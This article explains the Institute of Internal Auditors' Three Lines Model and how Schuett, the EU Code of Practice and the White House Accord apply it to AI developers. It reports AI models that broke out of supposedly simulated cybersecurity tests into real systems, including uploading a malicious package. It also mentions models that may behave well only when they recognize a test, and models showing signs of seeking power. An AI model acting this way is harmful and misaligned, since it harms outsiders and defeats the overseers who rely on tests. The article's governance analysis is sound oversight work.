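# The Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model and its use in AI governance

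## The model and its 2013 and 2020 versions

The Three Lines Model divides the work of managing risk inside an organization. The managers and staff who provide the product or service are the first line, and they manage the risks that come with it. Specialists in risk and compliance are the second line, and they advise, monitor and challenge the first. Internal auditors, who answer primarily to the board of directors, are the third line and assess how well the others do their work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international professional association for internal auditors, published the model in 2013 as the Three Lines of Defense and renamed it in a 2020 revision. The IIA dates from 1941, writes the profession's standards and has more than 265,000 members, according to *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), an issue of its newsletter for boards.

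Internal audit here means a unit, independent of management, that evaluates risk management, controls and governance, rather than any audit a company does on itself. A control is any action people take to manage a risk, such as requiring a second signature on a large payment. Assurance is an evidence-backed statement on whether risk management, controls and governance are adequate and work.

The model addresses how organizations assign responsibility for managing risk. A large company may employ compliance officers, quality inspectors, fraud investigators, risk specialists and internal auditors, who all deal with risk in some way. Unless someone divides the work among them, two teams may check the same thing while another risk goes unchecked because each team assumes it belongs to somebody else. In the worst cases, according to the IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management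 and Control* (2013), communication among these groups can shrink to a running argument about whose job something is. Risk management frameworks of the time helped companies list their risks but offered little guidance on who should do what about them. The model provides only that guidance, and contains no method for measuring a risk or deciding how much risk is too much.

### The 2013 version

In the 2013 version, which line a function belongs to depends on its relation to a risk. Operational managers own and manage the risk. They make up the first line because controls are built into the systems and processes they run. They identify and assess risks day to day, write the detailed procedures, supervise the employees who follow them and correct failures.

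The IIA wrote that a single line often proves inadequate in practice. Management therefore sets up other functions to help build the first line's controls and monitor whether they work. A risk management function helps managers define their target exposure to risk and report on it. One or more compliance functions monitor adherence to rules on matters such as health and safety or the environment. A controllership function monitors financial risks and financial reporting. These functions have some independence from operations, but they are part of management and can step in to change the controls themselves. They therefore "cannot offer truly independent analyses to governing bodies" (boards of directors or their equivalents).

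Internal audit provides that independent view. It covers the whole organization, including how the first and second lines do their work, and reports to both the governing body and senior management.

In this version, the three lines serve senior management and the board, which set the objectives and strategy and are not lines themselves. External auditors and regulators are outside the organization. The IIA allowed that a company could regard them as additional lines if everyone coordinates well, but cautioned that they generally gather less extensive information about risk than the internal lines do, because their missions are more specific. The IIA also wanted the three lines to be separate and clearly identified. Companies were to combine them only in exceptional situations, mainly in small organizations, and to tell the board what effect this would have. The paper was "strongly recommended"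 guidance, a category below the IIA's mandatory standards, so it was not binding.

### The 2020 version

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, offers a useful way to read the 2020 version. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, separates it into actors, roles and relationships. The actors number four:

- The governing body is accountable to stakeholders, such as shareholders, employees, customers and the public, for overseeing the organization. It decides how much risk the organization will accept.
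- Management acts to achieve the organization's objectives. Its work includes both first-line and second-line roles.
- Internal audit has the third-line role.
- External assurance providers, such as audit firms, give further assurance where the law demands it or where management or the board asks for it.

The governing body delegates responsibility and resources to management and oversees internal audit. Management and internal audit each report to the governing body, which therefore hears about the same risk through two channels, only one of which management controls. Management and internal audit also coordinate so that the auditors examine what matters and do not repeat work that others have done.

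Underneath the diagram the IIA set out six principles:

1. Governance requires structures that allow for accountability by the governing body, action by management, and assurance and advice from an independent internal audit function.
2. The governing body ensures that these structures exist and that the organization's objectives fit the interests its stakeholders put first.
3. Management's responsibility takes in both first-line and second-line roles. Specialists may perform some second-line roles, but managing risk always remains part of the first line's job.
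4. Internal audit gives independent, objective assurance and advice on whether governance and risk management are adequate and effective.
5. Internal audit must be independent of management's responsibilities. This requires accountability to the governing body, unfettered access to people, resources and data, and freedom from interference.
6. All the roles together create and protect value when they are aligned with each other and with stakeholders' interests.

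Principles 3 and 5 do most of the work, since they settle who may hold which job. Principle 6 is closer to an aspiration.

### One bank loan, seen from each line

Suppose a bank is considering a loan to a shop owner, secured on the shop's building. The board has already decided how large a loss on property lending the bank can tolerate. A loan officer studies the owner's accounts, has the building valued and decides whether to lend. The officer, the branch manager who supervises the decision and the back-office staff who register the mortgage all have first-line roles, and if the shop fails, the loss arises on their loan.

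The credit risk department has a second-line role. It drafted the rule capping a loan at a certain share of the building's value, watches whether the bank is lending too much in one town, and can dispute the officer's judgment. The compliance department checks that the contract follows lending law. Real lenders describe themselves similarly. The Nordic bank NOBA, for example, places business units and support functions in the first line and the Risk Control and Compliance functions in the second.

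Internal audit neither approves nor refuses the loan. Some months later, auditors test a sample of loan files to see whether the officers followed the rules, and whether the credit risk department would have noticed if they hadn't. Suppose the auditors find that officers have been accepting valuations supplied by the borrowers. The credit risk department, which looks only at portfolio totals, thought the branches were verifying each valuation, and the branches thought the department was, so nobody checked them. The chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, reports this to the board's audit committee, without managers present if necessary. Management must then fix the procedure.

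An outside audit firm may examine the same loans for the narrower purpose of checking whether the bank's accounts value them fairly. The order of events in this story is also a simplification. The IIA stresses that the numbering of the lines does not imply a sequence and that all the roles operate at once.

### What changed in 2020, and why

The IIA began reviewing the Three Lines of Defense in January 2019 and received comments from more than 2,000 practitioners. A working group prepared the revision with help from a 30-member advisory group, according to Compliance Week's *Comparing the IIA's new 'Three Lines Model' to the old one*.

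The most visible change was the removal of the word "defense" from the model's name. In *The Three Lines Model*, an explanation from December 2020, the IIA argued that the old name no longer fitted the official mission of internal audit, which includes advice and insight as well as assurance. The other reason was that organizations take risks to gain something. A bank could avoid bad debts by refusing every loan, but it would then have no business. "Risk management goes beyond mere defense," said Richard Chambers, then the association's president, when the IIA (2020) announced the revision.

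Critics had also complained that "lines" suggested silos and a fixed order of operations, and that the old diagram showed the board above the organization and disconnected from it. The IIA kept the numbering because people knew it, but now refers mostly to roles. A team, or even one person, can hold more than one kind of role.

The 2020 diagram also puts the first and second lines together in a single box marked management, because people in both lines make management decisions. A chief risk officer who sets a lending limit, for example, cannot afterwards give a detached opinion on whether the limit was right. The IIA describes such people as "in the kitchen making sausages". Reporting directly to the board, which the model permits and some financial regulators require, gives the chief risk officer a degree of independence, but the job is still a management job. The 2013 paper had already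 described second-line functions as management functions by nature, so the shared box was more a clarification than a reversal. The Chartered IIA's *The new Three Lines Model*, a guide for British and Irish auditors, described the 2020 changes as "not radical".

Disagreement about which roles belong in which line continued after the clarification. Zack (2020), in *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement*, complained that the 2013 version ranked compliance officers too low, and read the new text as placing the chief compliance officer in the first line. But the IIA's paper gives the chief compliance officer as an example of someone who leads second-line roles.

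The main change in the 2020 version is that organizations may choose whether to blend or separate first- and second-line roles, unless a regulator decides for them. In 2013, the IIA treated blending as an exception. The newer approach suits a small firm where one director runs sales and also handles compliance, but blending has raised concerns in banking. The Chartered IIA's *Risk management and internal audit* notes that a British parliamentary commission in 2013 attributed the model's failure in banks partly to blurred lines. *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from the financial markets standards body FMSB, cautions that in-between lines with names such as "1.5" or "1B" can dilute or fragment responsibility.

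Internal audit is different because its value to the board depends on its independence from management. Board members typically meet a few times a year and learn most of what they know about the organization from its managers. Without internal audit, the board would have to rely on managers to report their own fraud. The governing body therefore hires and fires the chief audit executive, and approves and funds the audit plan. The auditors make no management decisions and do not give assurance on anything they run or have recently run.

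A board may ask its chief audit executive to take charge of another activity, such as compliance, but it then needs a qualified third party to give assurance on that activity, because nobody can independently judge work they are responsible for. Auditors can give advice without losing their independence, as long as managers make the decision. A small company without internal auditors can hire an outside firm to perform the third-line role.

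### The revisions of 2024 and 2026

In September 2024 the IIA (2020) updated its paper to match the glossary of the new Global Internal Audit Standards, the profession's rulebook. The six principles stayed the same, but some definitions changed. In December 2020 the IIA had defined assurance as "independent confirmation and confidence". The updated paper defines it as a statement intended to raise stakeholders' confidence about governance, risk management and controls, judged against established criteria. Dropping independence from the definition fits the rest of the paper better, because the IIA accepts that managers and second-line specialists also give assurance. It claims only that internal audit's assurance is the most objective available inside the organization.

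A larger revision followed on July 8, 2026, when the IIA replaced the position paper with a new statement on the model. The IIA's *Statements of Position* page names boards as the main audience and reaffirms that safeguards must be in place whenever a chief audit executive takes on second-line work. The core structure is the same as in 2020, according to Mims's *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026) and *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) by Protecht, which sells risk management software. The new material mostly concerns how the lines coordinate and when they may rely on each other's work.

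However, the boundary of the second line has become less clear. The risk commentator Norman Marks points out that the 2013 diagram named six second-line functions, including security, quality and compliance. The 2020 version listed only objectives that second-line roles might focus on, and the 2026 statement gives no examples. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, Marks asks where an information security team now belongs, since it operates its own controls and also advises everyone else. He welcomes the 2026 description of the second line as giving expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, although the 2020 paper already used those words.

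Marks also recalls IIA leaders telling him in 2013 that they meant the model to explain internal audit, not to be a framework for organizations to adopt. While the IIA was drafting the 2026 text, the Society for Corporate Governance urged it, in *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026), to repeat that the model is neither a governance standard nor an auditing checklist. By then, some financial regulators had been treating the model as a requirement for years.

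### Origins and adoption

The model's origin is unclear. Schuett reports theories that it came from the military, sport or quality control, and dates it to the late 1990s or early 2000s. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, suggested a similar approach in 1999. The first explicit mention was probably in 2003, either in a report by the British financial regulator or in a paper by Roman Kräussl. According to Protecht, the regulator noted that many firms already used the approach, so the practice is presumably older than its first description. European associations of risk managers and internal auditors published a diagram of the model in 2010, and the IIA adapted that diagram in 2013.

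The financial crisis of 2007–2008 made the model popular. Failures of risk management had contributed to the crisis, and supervisors responded by paying more attention to chief risk officers and board risk committees and by recommending or, in some cases, requiring the three lines. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Senior Management* (2014) rules require licensed firms to be able to demonstrate that their three lines operate satisfactorily. The Central Bank of the UAE requires banks to use the approach for operational risk.

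Schuett reports two surveys of how widely organizations have adopted the model. Huibers (2015) drew on responses from 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries. Of those familiar with the model, 75% said that their organization followed it as the IIA describes it, so the share among all organizations was probably lower. Bantleon and colleagues (2021) surveyed 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, and 88% said that they had implemented the model. Among financial institutions, the figure was 96%.

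Schuett infers that most listed companies now use the model. That is plausible, but both surveys questioned internal auditors, whose association promotes the model, and an organization without an internal audit function would have had nobody to answer. An organization can also have three lines that don't work together closely. In a 2026 survey cited by the IIA, only 9% of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals said that their organization had a mature effort to integrate the assurance its various functions provide.

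Large technology companies were an exception to the trend. As of 2023, Schuett found no mention of the model in their filings with the US securities regulator, although all of them appeared to have an internal audit function. Schuett also found no public evidence that the smaller AI research labs used the model, and the article proposes how such companies could adopt it.

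## Assigning the three lines in an AI company

Schuett wrote for companies that build the most capable AI systems, both large technology firms such as Microsoft and Meta and smaller research labs such as OpenAI. He released a preprint in December 2022, and the journal *AI & Society* published a revised version in 2023. Earlier writers had mostly mentioned the three lines in passing. The US standards agency NIST, for example, suggested in a playbook that organizations adopt the model or something similar, but did not explain how. Schuett also found no thorough discussion of whether AI companies should want the model. He therefore asked how organizations that develop and deploy AI could implement it, and to what extent doing so would help reduce risks from AI.

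He is mainly concerned with harms to society, and less with lawsuits or damage to a company's reputation, although these concerns sometimes overlap, since preventing an accident also prevents the resulting lawsuit. This focus changes the model's purpose. A bank loses money when it makes a bad loan, so its board has its own reasons to ask about the risk. But when a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on people outside the company that built the model. Reporting such a risk to the board through the three lines doesn't ensure that the board will care about it.

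Schuett's sample organization chart places a chief executive below a board of directors, which has a risk committee and an audit committee. Product development teams and research teams form the first line. A risk management team and a legal and compliance team form the second. The third line is an internal audit team, whose head reports to the audit committee. The chart also includes an ethics board and outside assurance providers, which not every company has.

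### Research leads and product managers

Responsibility in the first line starts with the person who runs a single product or project. At a large technology company, this is usually the manager in charge of an AI product. If AI is only one component of a product, it is the person leading work on that component. In Schuett's example, the research lead for WaveNet, a speech-generating model inside Google Assistant, would be responsible for the model's risks. At a research lab, the senior researcher in charge of each project is responsible.

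Mid-level managers are responsible for a broader area, such as gaming products or research on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results). An executive has responsibility at the top, typically the chief technology officer for products or the chief scientific officer for research. Schuett advises against splitting the responsibility between two executives in most cases, because this can dilute it. But a model often begins as a research project and later becomes a product, so a company that follows the chart still has to decide when responsibility passes from one executive to the other.

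These managers have to identify risks, estimate how likely and how severe they are, and reduce them. To identify risks, they might use published lists of known risks, databases of past incidents or imagined scenarios. Their estimates would draw on tests of the model's capabilities, including dangerous ones, and on an assessment of the company's safeguards. To reduce the risks, they could train the model further to behave better, protect it from theft, or let customers use it only through the company's own servers. They also have to comply with the law and the company's ethical principles, and regularly tell the board how much risk remains.

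The methods on this list changed quickly. In the preprint, Schuett suggested that the first line estimate risks with general techniques such as Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates a range of outcomes from many random trials. The 2023 version instead emphasizes tests for dangerous capabilities. It also mentions safety frameworks, which tie required safeguards to a model's capabilities and which developers had just begun to publish. The same people are responsible in both versions, which gives some support to his decision to treat the assignment of responsibility separately from the choice of methods.

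### Risk, legal and compliance teams

The second line supplies legal, technical and ethical expertise about risk that researchers and product managers often lack. Its staff might draft a policy on testing models before release, advise on what counts as a fair outcome, or train engineers to handle personal data lawfully. They also check whether the first line's risk management works and object when it doesn't.

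Schuett expects them to track indicators such as the number of risks identified, the number of incidents and the share of staff trained. These figures need careful interpretation. A rise in reported incidents, for example, may mean that a company has become less safe or that its employees are more willing to report problems.

Most large technology companies already had risk management teams in 2023, but these mainly dealt with risks to the business. Schuett recommends widening their duties to cover harm to society. He is less in favor of a separate team for AI risk, since some risks could then end up being neither team's responsibility. Research labs usually had no risk management team, so they would have to create one or give the work to people in other teams. In either kind of company, a chief risk officer would be accountable for the risk management process and report to both the chief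 executive and the board's risk committee. The executives in charge of research and products would still be responsible for the risks.

The legal and compliance team is harder to place. It belongs to the first line if it is responsible for ensuring compliance, and to the second if it has no power to decide and only supports the first line, for example by writing legal opinions. Suppose a research lead wants to train a model on medical records. If the company's lawyer can forbid this, the lawyer shares responsibility for the outcome and has a first-line role. The role is second-line if the lawyer can only warn that the plan is probably illegal and the research lead may go ahead anyway.

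This test is stricter than the IIA's account of the second line, in which a chief risk officer may set limits that the first line must obey. If the test applied to everyone, the second line could not stop anything. Schuett proposes it only for the legal and compliance team, and it works best for finding out who will be accountable for a decision.

Schuett says that AI companies should "arguably" avoid assigning second-line work to their technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams. Although these teams already think about the harm AI can do, he says they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, so a company that uses them would first have to prepare them, perhaps with workshops.

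That reason alone isn't very strong, because people can learn to see their jobs differently. A better reason is that safety researchers often build the safeguards that the second line has to question. In the sample chart, the first line includes research teams led by a head of alignment, who works on making AI systems behave as intended. However, safety researchers may be the only employees who understand a model well enough to challenge its developers. A company that follows Schuett's advice would need to hire people with similar knowledge for its risk management team.

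OpenAI had something close to a dedicated risk management team in its Preparedness team, which judged whether a model had become dangerously capable. In 2023, Schuett named it as a notable exception to the lack of such teams at AI labs. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, an August 2026 post for the campaign group ControlAI, Bilge cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team.

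### Gaps in risk coverage

Schuett's three main arguments for the model are that it makes risk management more effective, helps the board oversee management, and helps address gaps in risk coverage. The first two depend largely on internal audit, while the third involves all three lines.

A gap in risk coverage can arise when two teams each rely on the other, as in the bank loan example. It can also arise when nobody is responsible for a risk, especially a diffuse one that no single product causes, or when the person responsible lacks the expertise, information or time to manage it. In each case, the company may fail to notice the risk, conclude that a system is safer than it is, and release it without enough protection. The Three Lines Model could prevent this by giving each risk an owner and having internal auditors look for risks left uncovered.

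One objection is that gaps in coverage may be rare, or may concern only minor risks because companies already pay attention to the major ones. Schuett replies that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, contains many entries, some of them classed as moderate or severe. He finds it plausible that gaps in coverage contributed to at least a few of these, but he knows of no public data on this and calls the issue speculative. His reply shows that incidents happen, but not how many of them a clearer division of work would have prevented.

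Another objection is that able and willing employees matter far more than an organization chart. Schuett replies that both such employees and the model are necessary, and that neither is sufficient alone. This overstates the need for the model, since an alert engineer can notice an unassigned risk at a company that doesn't use it, and other ways of dividing up the work might do just as well. But Schuett's conclusion doesn't depend on the model being necessary. He finds it plausible that the model would uncover some gaps that would otherwise go unnoticed.

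### An example from cybersecurity testing

AI developers test how well their models can break into computer systems, usually by giving a model a simulated network to attack. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which models broke into real systems belonging to others during such tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) also faulted the models for discounting evidence that the environment was real. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models reached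 beyond the test environment.

The following reading of these tests is the author's illustration, not an account of how Anthropic divided the work or why the misconfiguration happened.

The first line here is the team that runs the test. Before each run, it would have had to confirm that the model could not reach the internet, preferably by trying to connect from inside the test environment instead of relying on the settings. Someone with the authority to stop the run would also have had to watch it. Telling a model that everything around it is simulated does not restrict its access. If the connection is open, that instruction may make things worse by giving the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

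The second line would have had to write a rule requiring a recorded check of the connection before any such test started, and to ask whether that check would reveal a wrong setting. Once one test had reached the internet, a risk manager should also have asked every team running similar tests to stop and check theirs. Internal auditors would later have compared a sample of test records with the rule, and asked whether the risk managers would have noticed a missing check.

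Even competent people could fail to check that a test environment is closed, because the engineers who build it might expect the testers to check, while the testers assume the engineers already have.

The example also shows why a team's name doesn't determine which line it belongs to. Schuett lists knowledge of how to evaluate dangerous capabilities among the expertise the second line can offer. So a company might reasonably put its testing team there, since the team helps others understand the risks of a new model. But a test that could harm outsiders is also a source of risk, and the testers own that risk, so they have a first-line role for the test even if they have a second-line role for the model's release. If the company places them only in the second line, it may not assign anyone to question how they run their tests.

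Clearer responsibilities could have helped with the open connection, which somebody could have found by checking, but they would have helped less with the models' reckless behavior. A risk manager can insist that someone ask what a model would do on a real network, but changing that behavior means training the model differently.

### Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice

Since Schuett's article, public authorities have begun to describe how AI developers should divide up this work. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies decide for themselves whether to sign it, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter concerns responsibility for systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. It divides that responsibility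 into four parts:

- Oversight of how the company manages systemic risk goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership of the risks goes to the executives who run the activities that create them, such as research and product development. They pass parts of it down to the managers of particular research areas or products. Owners also manage the response to serious incidents.
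- Support and monitoring go to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer.
- Assurance that the company's risk management is adequate goes to someone such as a chief audit executive, who informs the board or the other independent body. An internal audit function or its equivalent supports this person, with outside assurance where appropriate.

A company that makes these assignments is presumed to have defined responsibilities properly. It may choose a different arrangement that suits its structure, and the Code has simpler options for smaller companies.

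The four parts correspond closely to Schuett's chart. Ownership is the first line, support and monitoring the second, and assurance the third, with the board above them. The Code is stricter about separating the first and second lines than the IIA, which has let organizations blend them since 2020. To benefit from the presumption, a larger developer has to make support and monitoring the responsibility of an executive who does not also run research or product development. For example, the chief scientific officer could not also be the chief risk officer.

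The Code is less firm about internal audit. It lists internal and external assurance providers among the organizational levels that share these responsibilities, but only if a company has them. A developer without internal auditors could therefore try to show that its board gets adequate assurance in some other way.

Under Commitment 8, the people responsible for systemic risk should also have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company should encourage a healthy attitude to risk, for example by letting employees challenge decisions. The rule on resources addresses cases where a company names someone responsible on its organization chart but doesn't equip that person to do the job.

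### The White House Accord

The United States has taken a looser approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the Accord is not limited to future systems smarter than humans.

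Companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of controls and audits, in Mascellino's summary of the Accord:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not gain access to computer systems in unintended ways.
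2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text allows for turning the measures into law later.

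It also contained no dates. The White House published some on December 3, 2026, after its AI task force met the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

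Under this timetable, the auditors may arrive a month before they have any minimum standards to audit against. This may not be a problem, since auditors need time to learn how a company works. But each company appears to set its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets its standards even if those standards are weak.

Parts of the Accord fit the three lines well. The people who operate the controls have first-line roles, and the board committee acts for the governing body. The outside auditor is an external assurance provider, which is a standard part of the Accord's arrangement but not of the IIA's model. The Accord is less clear than the EU Code about who owns the risks, because its first layer consists of controls and the signatories did not agree to make a particular executive answerable for the risks.

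The internal team could belong to either the second or the third line, because both check that controls work. Mascellino describes the board committee as hearing from "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the team is a form of internal audit. But the December commitment is to form a team "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like a second-line job. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the team is to be "empowered", but in both outlets' summaries only the outside auditor and the board committee have to be independent.

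Reporting to the board committee would give the team some independence from management, but that alone would not make it an internal audit function. If the chief technology officer hires the team's leader, sets its budget and decides what it examines, the company might still keep its promise under the Accord, but the team would be part of management. The outside auditor would then be the board's only source of independent assurance.

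## Internal audit at a frontier AI developer

Unlike outside auditors, who visit periodically, an internal audit team works at the company all year and can follow up on what it finds. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that the companies building the most capable models should have such a team. The preprint, later published in *Risk Analysis*, examines the third line in more depth than Schuett's article on the whole Three Lines Model.

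His argument starts from the board's dependence on managers for information. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but management knows much more about it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem.

A chief risk officer only partly solves the problem, because that officer is part of management. The chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how high the risk is. Suppose the chief risk officer reports that a new model gives no meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. The chief audit executive might add that the testers tried each question only once, so the result is weak evidence about what a patient attacker could get from the model. Even directors who know no biology could then see that they should ask for better tests.

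Schuett's cautionary example is OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Schuett admits it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed. Documented findings from an independent team might have helped the directors explain their decision, but auditors could not have given them the support they lacked from employees and investors.

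### What the auditors would examine

Much of the work would concern model evaluations, which test what a model can do. A developer may fail to test for a dangerous capability, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and ask industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum what other developers test for. Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in the real world. Schuett suggests that auditors try to predict later evaluation results from earlier ones, which would show decision-makers how far to trust the tests.

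The people who build a model often also test it during training, and they have reasons to play down a worrying result. Schuett proposes that auditors sit in on discussions of the results and challenge biased interpretations. This comes close to second-line work, so the auditors would have to leave the release decision to managers.

A harder problem is that most evaluations measure only behavior, and a model that could recognize a test might behave well only during the test. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for deception themselves, much as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for ways the company's safety methods could fail. That team is an example of how a developer can organize internal criticism without internal audit, but a team inside management doesn't give the board an independent view.

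Auditors could hire outside specialists to attack the company's systems and check whether it follows recognized standards for secure software. Auditors could also check whether the company complies with its safety framework. The frameworks Schuett examined commit developers to pause if their safeguards are too weak for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether the company had seriously considered if its safeguards were adequate or had only filled in the form.

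Schuett also wants internal audit to receive concerns from whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who don't work for the research lead and can take the matter to the board. Sensitive information would also stay inside the company. Schuett acknowledges this isn't a typical role for internal audit. It would work only if employees believed the auditors were independent.

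### Friction, capture and scarce skills

Auditors take up the time of executives and senior researchers, who may find them bureaucratic or fear that they will expose mistakes. They can also delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the risk assessment methods, and that fixing them could have added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay would benefit society and perhaps the company, because rushed releases can be costly. Alphabet lost 9% of its market value, about $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

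The Bard example only partly supports this reply. Investors punished Alphabet for an embarrassing product, but they may react less to a risk that falls on outsiders and has not yet caused harm. A company that waits two months for its auditors may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't. So society has a stronger reason to want the delay than the developer does. Schuett doesn't want to rely on voluntary adoption and expects that regulation will eventually be necessary.

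Executives can also influence auditors informally, even when the auditors officially report to the board. For example, an auditor who hopes to move into management later has a reason to soften a finding. Schuett proposes adding outside auditors, independent red teams (specialists who try to make a system fail) and ethics boards. But a company usually chooses and pays its outside auditors too. They protect better against executives' influence if the board hires them and receives their reports directly.

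The benefits of internal audit depend partly on the auditors' skills, and few people know both AI and internal audit, which has traditionally focused on finance. Schuett proposes that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. AI tools could do part of the audit work.

Even skilled auditors would lack an established method. They normally compare what a company does with agreed criteria, but the field has not settled on best practices for frontier AI, and any method could soon be outdated. The IIA proposed an AI auditing framework in a three-part series in 2017 and 2018. The first two parts discuss internal audit's role, but Schuett found those passages short and somewhat outdated.

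He suggests borrowing from information technology audits, where earlier research found that quality depends on factors such as a clear scope, enough time and support from senior management. Developers in a hurry to release a model may be unwilling to give auditors that time and support. Mascellino reports that the companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and these could eventually give auditors better criteria.

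### Auditing models, systems and governance

Schuett left open how a developer should set up internal audit in practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question. They wrote the paper for the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact in London, partly to inform guidance on Commitment 8 of the EU Code.

Auditors can work at three levels. At the level of the model, they might check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do, or whether its filters block harmful answers when users try to get around them. These audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards.

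An audit of systems covers the controls around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Auditors can adapt established methods from cybersecurity, and their findings stay valid longer. Auditors can learn whether the company would notice a successful attempt to bypass the model's safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed.

An audit of governance examines who makes decisions and with what information. It relies mainly on interviews and documents, so it is cheap and causes little disruption. However, good procedures on paper can hide technical failures. The credit reporting company Equifax had documented its risks and its rules for handling incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them in its 2017 data breach.

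Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in combining the levels, and show how auditors could choose what to examine. They start with a risk, such as criminals using a model for a catastrophic cyberattack, and trace the steps that would lead to the harm. Each point where the company could prevent that harm is a candidate for an audit: the capability tests, the filters, the monitoring after release, the incident response and the decision to release the model.

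The paper also gives a hypothetical example of an audit finding. Auditors discover that the company's incident logs keep too little of each conversation, and that routine deletion removed key data before anyone could investigate. They recommend keeping flagged sessions longer, perhaps for 90 days. The company's security team could fix this easily, but may not notice the problem until it needs the data.

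### Access to sensitive information

Internal auditors normally expect unrestricted access to whatever they need. At a frontier developer, that access creates a risk of its own. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues sort the information into four types, with different consequences if the company withholds it:

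| Information | Examples | What auditors cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, board minutes, policies | Plan their work properly or assess governance in depth |
| Procedural | Internal procedures, system documentation, evaluation methods | Judge the design of controls |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Find out whether staff follow the procedures |
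| Technical | Model weights, logs, code, detailed test results | Check directly how models and technical safeguards behave |

Structural information is the easiest to share, because much of it is already public or nearly so. Operational information is more sensitive, but audits without it can be badly misleading. For example, auditors found that Boeing staff systematically failed to follow the company's documented procedures for the 737 MAX.

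Technical information is the most dangerous to share. The company can limit how much auditors see and for how long, record their sessions, or let them work only in a closed environment. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, time-limited access to the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. Auditors who can't get enough evidence should give only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions, so that the board knows what nobody has checked.

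### Who should do the auditing

In-house auditors know the company well, can follow a problem until someone fixes it, and work within its existing security measures. Outsiders may still doubt their independence. Technical staff who become auditors also need a waiting period before they audit controls they helped design.

A developer can instead outsource the whole internal audit function. This is quick to set up, and the provider brings a tested method and experience from other organizations. The British bank Monzo started this way in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024. But an outside firm may know little about how the developer's systems work, and it has a conflict of interest if it also sells the developer advice or tools. The developer would also have to share sensitive data widely or restrict the audit.

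Gomez and colleagues favor a mixture, in which a chief audit executive employed by the company brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The chief audit executive is responsible for the audit plan, knows the organization and checks that managers correct problems. The specialists supply skills that the internal team lacks and make the findings more credible to outsiders. The company can also restrict its most sensitive material to the internal auditors, or even to the chief audit executive alone.

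METR, a research organization that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself. This approach protects secrets, but outside reviewers have to trust many of the answers. An internal auditor with full access could check those answers for the board.

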